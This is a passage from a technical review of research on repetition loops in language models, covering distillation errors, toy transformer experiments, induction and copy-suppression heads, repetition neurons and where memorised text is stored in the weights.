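Chat models rarely produced loops by 2023, but loops returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. They used a deliberately strict definition, counting a response as looping only if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. When they required only ten appearances of a ten-token sequence, one model's looping rate rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all of the additional cases were harmless, such as an expression that a calculation needed repeatedly.

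All nine models looped under greedy decoding. The table gives the rates for two families:

| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 billion | 4% |

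The OpenThinker3 models are the most informative. Their developers made them by distillation, in which a small student model trains on text written by a larger teacher. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, but the smallest student looped in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%. Repetition in the training text can't explain the whole difference, because the teacher wrote that text and seldom looped. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

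Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They would find the answer and then keep announcing that they were about to present it, which happened more often when the problem was easy enough to solve.

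Raising the temperature largely removed loops, but the students' responses were still much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that randomness hides the errors without correcting them. The responses could also be longer just because smaller models are worse at mathematics.

One case shows more directly what the student has failed to learn. In the problem, someone sorts twelve letters into six two-letter words. The student, the smallest OpenThinker3 model, counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response off just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature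 of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check each one for a useful insight. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

### How a hard step leads to a loop

Pipis and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how this could happen. Suppose that a proof can be in any of $n$ equally common situations, each with a different correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$, and with probability $p$ restates a fact it has already established. The student can learn the restatement easily, but it can't tell the $n$ situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these $q_0$ for restating and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the possible next steps. Training minimises the average loss:

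$$\ell=-p\ln q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n}q_i=1.$$

At the minimum, each probability is proportional to the weight on its logarithm. Those weights already sum to one, so

$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

This is their Proposition 3.1. With $p=0.3$, the student's probabilities are:

| Situations it can't tell apart ($n$) | Restating | Each possible next step | Greedy choice |
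|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Correct step |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A guess at the next step |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Restating |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Restating |

With five situations, the student gives moving on a total probability of 0.70, as the teacher does. But it divides that probability among five options of 0.14 each, while the easy action, restating the fact, keeps 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact. If the same choice then recurs, the student will restate the fact again and enter a loop.

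Repetition loops don't require copying. A model with no access to its earlier output would also loop, because it would make the same choice whenever it reached the same point. A transformer, however, does have access to how often it has reached that point, and this information might make it either less or more likely to continue the loop.

To find out which, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers on a navigation puzzle. Each puzzle is a small map in which a start point leads to a junction. Five paths of four steps each run from the junction, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives the map as a shuffled list of connections. Most moves are easy because there is only one way forward, but at the junction the model has to work out which path ends at the goal. At each point, the training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with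 probability 0.3, as in the example above.

Under greedy decoding, a model with 85 million parameters kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, while choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%. At higher temperatures it looped far less but did no better than chance, succeeding about 20% of the time.

In another version, the training routes sometimes included a wrong turn followed by backtracking. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on these routes reached the goal in 72% of puzzles, taking 67 tokens on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Random sampling got the model out of the loop, but it still hadn't learned which path to take.

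When the paths were only two steps long, the same model learned the puzzle almost perfectly and did not loop in the original version. Smaller models still struggled. In a variant with more possible labels for the points on the map, a one-layer model under greedy decoding went back from the junction about 53 times per puzzle and a two-layer model about 10 times, while the 12-layer model never did. These results reproduce the effects of difficulty and model size seen in real reasoning models.

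The proposition predicts that small models will give going back its correct probability of 0.3, but the one-layer model gave it 0.53 on average at the junctions it visited. Small models may give the easy action too much probability, besides failing to learn the hard one.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no option is hard to learn. In a second experiment, each training route followed a randomly chosen path from the junction to its end and, if the goal wasn't there, returned to the start. The ideal model gives each of the five paths a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted, so a path with a slightly higher probability than the others on one visit to the junction was usually still the most probable on the next.

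Greedy decoding always picks the model's top choice, even when the model prefers it only slightly. With greedy decoding, the model went down its most-visited path nearly 12 times per puzzle on average and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles. At the higher temperatures tested, its success rate was about 99%. At a temperature of 1, its routes were also as short as those in the training data, so randomness is an adequate fix for the looping here.

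Copying the previous choice can't fully explain the pattern, because the model's second choice also stayed the same from one visit to the next in 60% of cases. Greedy decoding never selects the second choice, so the model had not just taken that path.

Pipis and colleagues stopped the looping with a small change to the training data. They lowered the probability that a training route would take a path it had already tried by 0.1. The resulting model never took the same path twice under greedy decoding, and it solved every puzzle.

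The two mechanisms can combine. In a version with ten paths, the training routes took the correct path half of the time and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Suppose a model can't distinguish the paths until it has tried one and found it wrong. It can then give that path its training probability, 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path already found to be wrong becomes the most likely choice. Trained models did take the same path repeatedly, about 17 times on average.

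### Where the growing confidence comes from

Self-reinforcement also occurs in reasoning models. In two looping responses that Pipis and colleagues examined, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 as the loop continued. But in the first navigation puzzle, the model looped even though the probability of going back stayed roughly constant from visit to visit. Looping therefore doesn't require self-reinforcement, at least in this small model.

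The researchers produced the effect by changing the training data. They replaced one route in a thousand with one that went back and forth between the start and the junction. This made little difference to the model's first few moves, but once it had gone back several times, the probability that it would do so again climbed towards 1. In the original puzzle, at a temperature of 0.2, the model went back about 34 times on average, compared with 6 times without the repetitive routes. In the second experiment, one route in a hundred had to be repetitive before the probability climbed like this. A few very repetitive web pages might have the same effect on a language model.

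Repetitive context can make a good model loop too. On another AIME problem, the small OpenThinker3 model reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it found the error in all five attempts. When it continued from a much later point, after the student had repeated itself, it looped in all five. The teacher's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the text it was continuing. This result is easier to explain if something in the model copies from its context.

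### Impasses and shifts of attention before a loop

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens just before a loop begins. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many decimal places and solving logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, compared with 7% of AIME problems. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, looped on about 5% of the 700 problems.

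Numerical loops, in which digits repeat, appeared in every kind of model. Statement loops, in which sentences repeat, occurred mostly in reasoning models, where they appeared in up to 45% of responses. In the other open models, they never appeared in more than 3%.

Statement loops usually began when the model couldn't solve the problem but kept trying. It would write "But" or "Wait" and try again. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, such words became unusually dense just before the loop and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. At this stage the model was already repeating ideas, since the internal representations of its sentences had started to cycle even though the wording still differed.

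Once exact repetition begins, a different pattern keeps it going. The model attends mostly to the first tokens, which act as attention sinks, and to the most recent ones. As the repeated text fills the recent context, it receives more attention and makes further repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether the loops would stop, so either shift could be a symptom rather than a cause. The early signs can still help predict loops. A detector that monitors the model's internal state predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, with false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

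Proposition 3.1 would predict an impasse, since the useful step is hard and retrying is easy. But Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The conflict may arise partly because Duan and colleagues combine two kinds of loop that follow opposite trends. In their figures for the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10% to 4% of responses as models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, while numerical loops rose from 19% to 26%. Small models may get stuck more often because they can't find the next step, but this wouldn't explain why larger ones repeat strings of digits more often.

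### Models that share a corpus but behave differently

If repetition in the training text determines how models loop, models of similar size trained on the same text should loop in similar ways. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, compares 17 models and finds that such models don't, which is the most serious difficulty for the data view.

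The test starts from two random tokens. The model picks the most probable next token, and from then on it sees only the last two tokens at each step. Vera Zúñiga did this from 96 starting pairs and recorded how often the model ended up repeating a single token for ever. Seven of the models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and fall into two groups of similar size:

| Approximate parameters | Model | Runs that end in one repeated token |
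|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Pythia | 46% |
| 400 million | RWKV | 1% |
| 400 million | Mamba | 1% |
| 150 million | Pythia | 43% |
| 150 million | GPT-Neo | 5% |
| 150 million | RWKV | 0% |
| 150 million | Mamba | 0% |

GPT-Neo behaves like the recurrent networks RWKV and Mamba, even though it is a transformer like Pythia and comes from the same laboratory. The recurrent models' lack of the usual kind of attention heads therefore can't be the whole explanation for how they differ from Pythia. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo also held in larger and smaller versions of both.

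Different models often arrived at the same token. The larger GPT-Neo models arrived at the line-break token in more than half of their runs, more often than most of the Pythia models did. The Pythia models then kept producing line breaks, whereas the GPT-Neo models moved on to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine which token a model arrives at, and that some unidentified property of the trained network determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

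The measurement is very narrow. A model that sees only two tokens can't use an earlier sentence, so the test is weak evidence about the usual kind of loop. When the window grew to 16 tokens, the share of runs ending in a single repeated token fell to zero in four of six models. Putting nine tokens of text before the start also changed the results drastically. Because the window is finite, every run must eventually cycle, so a low score means only that a model doesn't settle on *one* repeated token, and it may still repeat a longer sequence.

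Vera Zúñiga says that a comparison of existing models can't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the result. The models also differ in their tokenizers and the order of their training data, among other things. Pythia is the only family trained on the Pile that behaves this way, so the contrast may be specific to that corpus.

Another test compares two versions of Pythia, one of them trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The scores were 46% and 43%. This is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter, because the cleaned copy was smaller and the model trained on it for nearly one and a half passes, which reintroduced some repetition.

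The comparison also counts against the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where a test was possible, the token on which runs most often ended had very high inflow, but so do most common tokens. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, its inflow was unusually high in only one model.

These results count against the claim that the corpus alone determines how a model loops. They count much less against the claim that imperfect learning causes loops, since two model families could easily make different errors when learning the same text.

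### How training text produces induction heads

The data view and the copying view are compatible, because training text also determines whether a model develops induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition this takes, using two numbers. Frequency is how often a token A reappears after an earlier A followed by a token B. Reliability is how often B then follows A again. If "Marie" keeps reappearing and "Curie" nearly always comes next, both are high.

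They generated text with the word-pair statistics of ordinary web pages, set the two numbers to 60 different combinations, and trained a small two-layer model on each. Induction heads formed in some models and not in others, with a clear boundary between them:

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, B has to follow A about 20% of the time when A recurs at half of all positions, and about 89% of the time when A recurs at only 1% of positions. How reliably B follows A matters more than how often A recurs, even when the total number of repeated pairs is the same. Induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed it 30% of the time, but not when those two values were swapped. This makes sense because copying what came next last time helps only if it tends to come next again.

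Aoyama and colleagues found a similar threshold with real web text. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated word pair. They also did not form when the model saw at most 16 tokens at a time, probably because such short passages rarely contain a repeat. But repetition alone was not enough. In artificial text where each word was otherwise independent of the one before, no head achieved a high prefix-matching score, however often pairs recurred.

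When the heads start to form depends on the amount of text in each training step. If a batch contains $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, they start to form after about $e^{13.26}/(B^{0.37}C^{0.62})$ steps. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is roughly 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* identifies individual training examples that strengthen induction heads. The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to a head while it was forming, then retrained four small Pythia models with some passages removed or duplicated. Removing the most influential passages, up to 10% of the total, slowed the growth of the heads, and duplicating them usually sped it up. Removing or duplicating random passages had little effect. Many of the influential passages were XML files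 and LaTeX documents full of repeated markup, and some were meaningless strings that repeated the same few characters.

Repetitive training text could therefore cause loops by leading the model to develop induction heads, which then copy from the model's own output. But the amount of repetition in a corpus probably affects looping through more than the strength of these heads. In the retraining experiments, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential passages. Induction scores rose even when the model learned from only 5% of its usual examples. If most natural text contains enough repetition to produce working induction heads, then the differences that Li and colleagues found between more and less repetitive training text need a further cause, such as how strongly the rest of the network relies on what those heads copy.

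## Whether repetition loops depend on copying heads

If copying heads cause repetition loops, removing those heads should prevent or end the loops. If loops come from repetitive training text, or from steps a model failed to learn, many should still begin without the heads. A third view is that several mechanisms cause loops, and that these can produce identical text and act together in the same loop.

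Mahaut and Franzon (2025) argue for this third view in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They made a model produce the same loops in two different contexts and looked for differences in how it produced them.

### The same loops in two contexts

Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, cut each to its first 50 characters and let Pythia-1.4B continue it for up to 300 tokens under greedy decoding. In 82% of cases the model began repeating a sequence of two or more tokens, which they call a natural loop. They then prompted the model with each repeated sequence written out twice, without the text that had led up to it, and the model continued the loop every time. These prompted loops resemble in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context, so we should most expect copying heads to be involved in them.

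In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle, but in prompted loops the probability started much lower and rose steeply once the sequence had appeared twice. The experimental design explains some of this difference. Greedy decoding chose the tokens in a natural loop, so each was already the most probable token in its context. When the same words are placed at the start of a prompt, they lack the earlier text that made them likely.

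To compare the heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a map from each head's output to the vocabulary. They then checked whether the head favoured the loop's next token or the likeliest token that would break the loop. Four heads stood out:

| Head | Natural loops | Prompted loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades | Favours the loop throughout |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades slowly | Favours the loop early, then fades faster |
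| Layer 8, head 12 | Favours the loop | Opposes the loop |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Has little effect | Favours the loop |

In natural loops, most of the other heads pushed a little towards the loop and none pushed clearly against it. In prompted loops, most had almost no effect, while a few pushed against the loop more strongly with each cycle.

Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts with small contributions from many heads, and its first repeats then activate the heads that copy from context. This is plausible, but they measured only what each head pushes the output towards and did not remove any heads. They also link the two shared heads to copying based on their timing rather than a prefix-matching score, so these may not be induction heads.

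The natural loops also involve some copying at the start. Given the natural prompt "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", the model repeated "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download". The words "720p HD Free Download" were already in the prompt, so an induction head could have copied them.

The last comparison used top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs repeated something, but often not the original loop. When the prompt contained several copies, prompted loops mostly kept their exact wording even at high $p$, whereas natural loops varied more. In the film example, the prompted version repeated the Mortal Kombat line at thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The natural version repeated a different title at 0.2, began describing a superhero film at 0.6 and did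 not loop at 1.

This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks, because a loop's resistance to sampling depends only on its probabilities, whatever mechanism produced them. Chen and Wang prove that if $p$ is above one half, top-p sampling can only pick the loop's next token wherever that token has a probability of at least $p$. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages they tested could not leave the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions.

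The two mechanisms may also be hard to separate in small models. Pythia-70M looped on 99% of the sentences and relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B looped on 83%, and its heads behaved much like those of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Mahaut and Franzon consider the 6.9B results less reliable because they ran that model at reduced numerical precision.

### Why copying can take over after two copies

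The simple induction circuit suggests why the shared heads become active at the second cycle. Suppose a model is about to loop on *mip tov rul*, and none of these tokens has occurred before. The table shows what an induction head would promote at each step:

| Step | Loop so far | Next token | What an induction head promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing yet) | mip | no match |
| 2 | mip | tov | no match |
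| 3 | mip tov | rul | no match |
| 4 | mip tov rul | mip | no match |
| 5 | mip tov rul mip | tov | tov |
| 6 | mip tov rul mip tov | rul | rul |
| 7 | mip tov rul mip tov rul | mip | mip |

The circuit can't supply the first four tokens. The repetition starts at step 4, so something else has to cause it, such as a habit learned from repetitive text or a hard step that the model can't take. From step 5, the head can help complete the second copy. At step 7, it can also help return to the beginning, because *rul* has now been followed by *mip* once. After two full copies, copying alone could keep the loop going.

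This would also explain why the teacher model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped when it continued from a point where its student had already repeated itself, but not when it continued from an earlier point.

In real text, most sentences end in a full stop, so an induction head has earlier full stops to match even at step 4. If the last few sentences all began with "I have been using", the head will promote "I" after the next full stop too. Copying heads could therefore help start loops in text that is already formulaic.

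### Repetition neurons

Other researchers have looked for the cause of loops in the MLP layers. In *Repetition Neurons*, Tatsuya Hiraoka and Kentaro Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They marked the point in each text where the repeated sequence appears for the second time. For every neuron $n$, they compared its average activation over the 30 tokens from that point on with its average over the 30 tokens before:

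$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\text{before}}.$$

The neurons with the largest differences are the repetition neurons. The last layer contains the most, and a second cluster is in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2B, the strongest repetition neurons become more active as the loop continues.

Neurons that respond to repetition may not cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui switched these neurons off in 100 new looping texts, starting where each loop began. Up to 25% of the texts stopped looping, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. In one text, Gemma-2B got stuck on "The driveway?" while listing parts of a house. With 600 repetition neurons off, it left the list and wrote an ordinary paragraph about what people like and dislike in their homes.

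They also switched the neurons on in texts that had not looped, by adding 1 to each activation. This caused more loops than doing the same to random neurons, though the random neurons also caused many. The comparison is hard to interpret because forcing hundreds of neurons on damages a model badly. One passage about kitchen sinks is more informative. After the intervention, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then repeated sentences it had written *before* it. The neurons seem to promote copying of earlier text, as we would expect if they amplify a signal from copying heads.

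If repetition loops depend on copying heads, repetition neurons might be concentrated near induction heads. In Gemma-2B, both have two peaks at similar depths, but the highest peak is in layer 14 of 18 for induction heads and layer 18 for neurons. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the peaks don't clearly match. In all three models, some of the early repetition neurons instead lie near heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, not to the tokens that followed them. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons respond to these heads in early layers and play a different role in later ones. They say the pattern depends on the model's architecture but don't identify which architectural feature matters.

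Layer position is a weak test because every layer can read what all the earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so a head in layer 10 can drive a neuron in layer 30. Gemma-2B also has only 18 layers, compared with 32 in the Pythia model and 28 in the LLaMA model, so its peaks are more likely to coincide by chance.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the connection by removing induction heads and late repetition neurons from Llama-3.1-8B. On tasks that required the model to recognise patterns in its prompt, removing both together did more harm than removing either alone. They infer that the heads detect repetition and then activate the neurons. But if the signal ran only from the heads through the neurons, completely removing either would do as much harm as removing both. Either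 the two also work separately or neither removal was complete.

### Repetition features

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers study features instead. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a model's internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large set:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that concept is present in $x$. Adding a multiple of $d_i$ to $x$ strengthens the feature.

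Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method on three models. They first looked for the layers that most favour "Jack" over "Jackson" after an input such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack". These were in the middle and at the end of each network. They then boosted the features in the two strongest layers one at a time, and counted one as a repetition feature if the resulting text scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words. The table gives average scores on questions that ask for lists:

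| Model and layer | Unchanged | Random features boosted | Repetition features boosted | Repetition features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The high scores after boosting are unsurprising, since Yao and colleagues selected the features for this effect. Switching the features off is the better test, and it reduced repetition on questions that ask for lists. It made little difference on other questions, where the models repeated themselves less to begin with.

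Even so, the measure counts single words that recur, even when there is no loop. The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concern names, times and mathematics. Boosting a feature for names could make a model write one name after another, which would raise the score without any copying. Yao and colleagues did not test whether induction heads activate these features.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, argue that repetition leaves traces much earlier in the network. Working mainly with models that accept images, they induced loops with specially constructed images and prompts. They then compared what each layer added to the residual stream at positions one loop length apart. Their method picked out shallow layers, and damping selected values there cut loop rates by 57% on average.

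The early traces may partly result from the comparison method, which pairs positions holding the same token in a looping text but neighbouring positions, usually holding different tokens, in a normal text. Early layers depend heavily on the current token, so their outputs at the paired positions would be similar in a loop whatever caused it. The drop in loop rates after damping early layers is harder to dismiss. But damping also changes the information that induction heads read later, so the drop doesn't show that loops are independent of those heads.

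### Conflicting results from removing induction heads

Doan and colleagues also took 100 looping texts from Llama-3.1-8B and switched off heads at the point where the repetition began. Switching off the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (31 of 1,024) sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs. This is direct evidence that induction heads help loops continue.

This evidence is weaker because removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, and removing larger shares of the induction heads brought some of it back. Doan and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of heads is responsible. However, they found in their other tasks that removing induction heads easily breaks this model's output, so some text may have stopped looping because it became incoherent.

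In GPT-2, removing induction heads increased repetition rather than reducing it. The evidence comes from a small independent project described in a forum post. The author noticed that GPT-2 small continued "The capital of India is" with "home", but with "India" after its induction heads were removed. To test this more widely, the author removed the six strongest induction heads and measured local repetition, roughly the share of tokens that had already occurred in the last few lines. It rose by 0.31 on average, whereas removing other heads at random lowered it by 0.02. The increase was largest with about four heads removed and then shrank. GPT-2 medium showed a similar but weaker effect.

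This result supports only tentative conclusions, because both models have fewer than 400 million parameters and the measure counts recurring tokens whether or not the text loops. Restoring the heads' original outputs reversed 96.5% of the change. The paper presents this as causal evidence, but it adds little to the original comparison, because putting back what was removed should undo the effect.

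The result is still worth considering because a stronger study is consistent with it. When Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads from base versions of Llama and Mistral, the models became more likely to repeat the current word.

The findings may be compatible, because the experiments removed the heads at different times. Doan and colleagues removed them after a repeat had begun. The GPT-2 models ran without induction heads from the start, so they couldn't make good use of earlier text and may have defaulted to words that were already prominent. Older recurrent networks, which had no attention heads, were also prone to loops. Induction heads could make a model less likely to enter a loop but also help keep it in one after it starts.

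### Heads that suppress copying

Some heads suppress copying, which may also explain the GPT-2 result. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one such head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

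They tested this account first by calculating, from the model's weights, which tokens the head suppresses when it attends to a given token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten it suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained.

On random sequences shown twice, the same head lowered the probability of the token that came next the first time more than any other head in the model did. McDougall and colleagues call this anti-induction. Such a head attends to the same position as an induction head but has the opposite effect on the output. Both kinds of head can have high prefix-matching scores, because the score measures only where a head attends. If the six heads removed from GPT-2 small included a suppression head, removing that head alone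 could have increased repetition. Doan and colleagues also selected heads by this score, so they may have removed some heads that were suppressing loops.

Copy suppression can also make copying heads look less important than they are. Suppose copying heads add 4 to the logit of a loop's next token, and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1.5. If we remove the copying heads, the suppression head no longer has a copied prediction to suppress, so the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4.

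McDougall and colleagues measured this kind of compensation on sentences that mention John and Mary and stop just before naming the person Mary gave something to. They removed the three main heads that copy "John" into the answer. Later heads made up for some of the loss, and two suppression heads accounted for 39% of that recovery. Backup heads, which copy more when the usual heads are missing, also contributed. A careful experiment on loops would therefore hold the outputs of suppression and backup heads at their original values while removing the copying heads.

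Copy suppression may also explain why some heads opposed prompted loops in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment. These heads opposed the loops more strongly with each cycle, as the copied token became more predictable. But tokens become just as predictable in natural loops, which no head clearly opposed. McDougall and colleagues also found only weaker copy suppression in Pythia, the model family Mahaut and Franzon used, so the explanation is uncertain.

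### How to tell whether copying heads start, sustain or accompany loops

These results bear on whether copying heads start loops, sustain loops that began for another reason, or are active only because the text is repetitive.

Experiments on Google's Gemma 4 models suggest that starting a repetition loop and sustaining it can depend on different parts of a network. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked these models for long lists. In one answer, the smallest model named the first 47 of the 88 constellations mostly correctly, then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. When the researchers switched off one layer at a time during a loop, layers 13 to 15 had the most influence on the loop's next token, but the edits that best prevented loops were in layers 10 and 12. Reversing the output of a single neuron in layer 10 stopped the loops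 on the prompts used to find that neuron. The researchers distinguish the layers that write the repeated token from the layers where an edit changes whether the model enters the loop.

They also found no circuit common to all loops. The edit for the largest model involved 1,062 neurons. Even for loops from the same prompt, lists of the 100 most important neurons overlapped by only about 10% in one model and 20% in another. Across the four models, the edits reduced loops on new prompts from 46 to 12 out of 384 outputs. When the two larger models were allowed longer outputs, they sometimes wrote thousands of tokens correcting themselves about facts they couldn't recall. This variety fits the view that several mechanisms cause loops. But the edits changed MLP components, so they don't show what copying heads contribute.

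To find out whether copying heads start loops, researchers would have to disable them before anything has repeated. They could take prompts that reliably lead to loops, let the heads work normally on the prompt, and block them from attending to the model's own output. They would then measure how often the model returns to the beginning of a sequence it has just written, as in step 4 above. Blocking random heads in the same layers would provide a control. If the model returns just as often with its copying heads blocked, they don't start those loops.

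Another test uses versions of a model saved during training. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of attacks that waste computing power, describe a copying circuit that develops late in training and a natural form of repetition that appears very early, in which attention collapses onto tokens such as line breaks. If versions saved before the model has any induction heads already loop in this way, induction heads can't be starting those loops.

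Whether copying heads **sustain** loops is easier to test. Researchers could let a loop run for two, five or ten copies and then remove the heads. They wouldn't need to generate many outputs, because Chen and Wang's method feeds a model its own loop and measures the probability of each next token. If removing the heads lowered each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, a ten-token loop would have a 35% chance of completing its next copy, down from about 90%. Greedy decoding would continue the loop in both cases, so researchers should also check whether the most probable token changes. On the several-mechanisms view, removal should weaken prompted loops immediately, but natural loops mainly from the second cycle on. Doan and colleagues' result favours a sustaining role, though incoherent output could also explain it.

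*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* suggests a version of this test that takes little compute. The Pythia models stayed on the line-break token once they reached it, whereas the larger GPT-Neo models moved on. The models saw only two tokens at a time, but an induction head still has a match when both tokens are the same. Removing the Pythia models' induction heads and repeating the test would show whether those heads keep the models on the line-break token.

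The claim that copying heads only accompany loops is the hardest to establish, because if it is true, removing them will change nothing. A null result would be convincing only if the experiment also removed the backup heads and held the suppression heads fixed. As a second check, researchers could use activation patching to insert the copying heads' outputs, saved during a loop, at the same token in a text that isn't looping. If the model then begins to repeat, the heads do more than accompany the loop.

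## How memorised text is reproduced from the weights

When a memorised passage isn't in the context, a model has to recall it from its weights, and researchers disagree about how this happens. Some have looked for particular heads, connections or parameters that carry out recall, and have found candidates in small models. Others argue that a model rebuilds a memorised passage with the same abilities it uses to write any other text, so there is no separate memory to find or switch off.

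### A head that attends to rare words

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from the Pile, each 100 tokens long. Under greedy decoding, it reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which the model got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

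Changing a single distinctive word in the prompt could greatly shorten the text reproduced verbatim. In a passage from a newsletter's sign-up page, replacing "email" with a random token shortened the exact match by 45 tokens, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. On average, however, such changes affected memorised passages less than other text.

To find where the memory might be, the researchers used gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would change the loss on a passage. Memorised passages had relatively large gradients in the lower layers. The researchers then looked for weights they could change to make a memorised passage less likely without affecting other passages. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since counting starts at zero) stood out. Fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients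 made the model forget memorised passages more thoroughly than fine-tuning all the weights, and affected other passages less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

In the newsletter passage, this head attended mostly to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in its layer attended to punctuation and common words. Across the corpus, the rarer a token was, the more attention it received from this head, with a correlation of −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a passage's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest of the passage. Rare words would identify a passage well, since few texts contain "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" together.

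The signature is only a hypothesis. The evidence for this head comes from gradients and attention patterns, not from switching the head off, and activation patching identified other components. The head also favoured rare words in text that the model had not memorised, so it may pick out what any passage is about.

### Circuits that start and sustain recall

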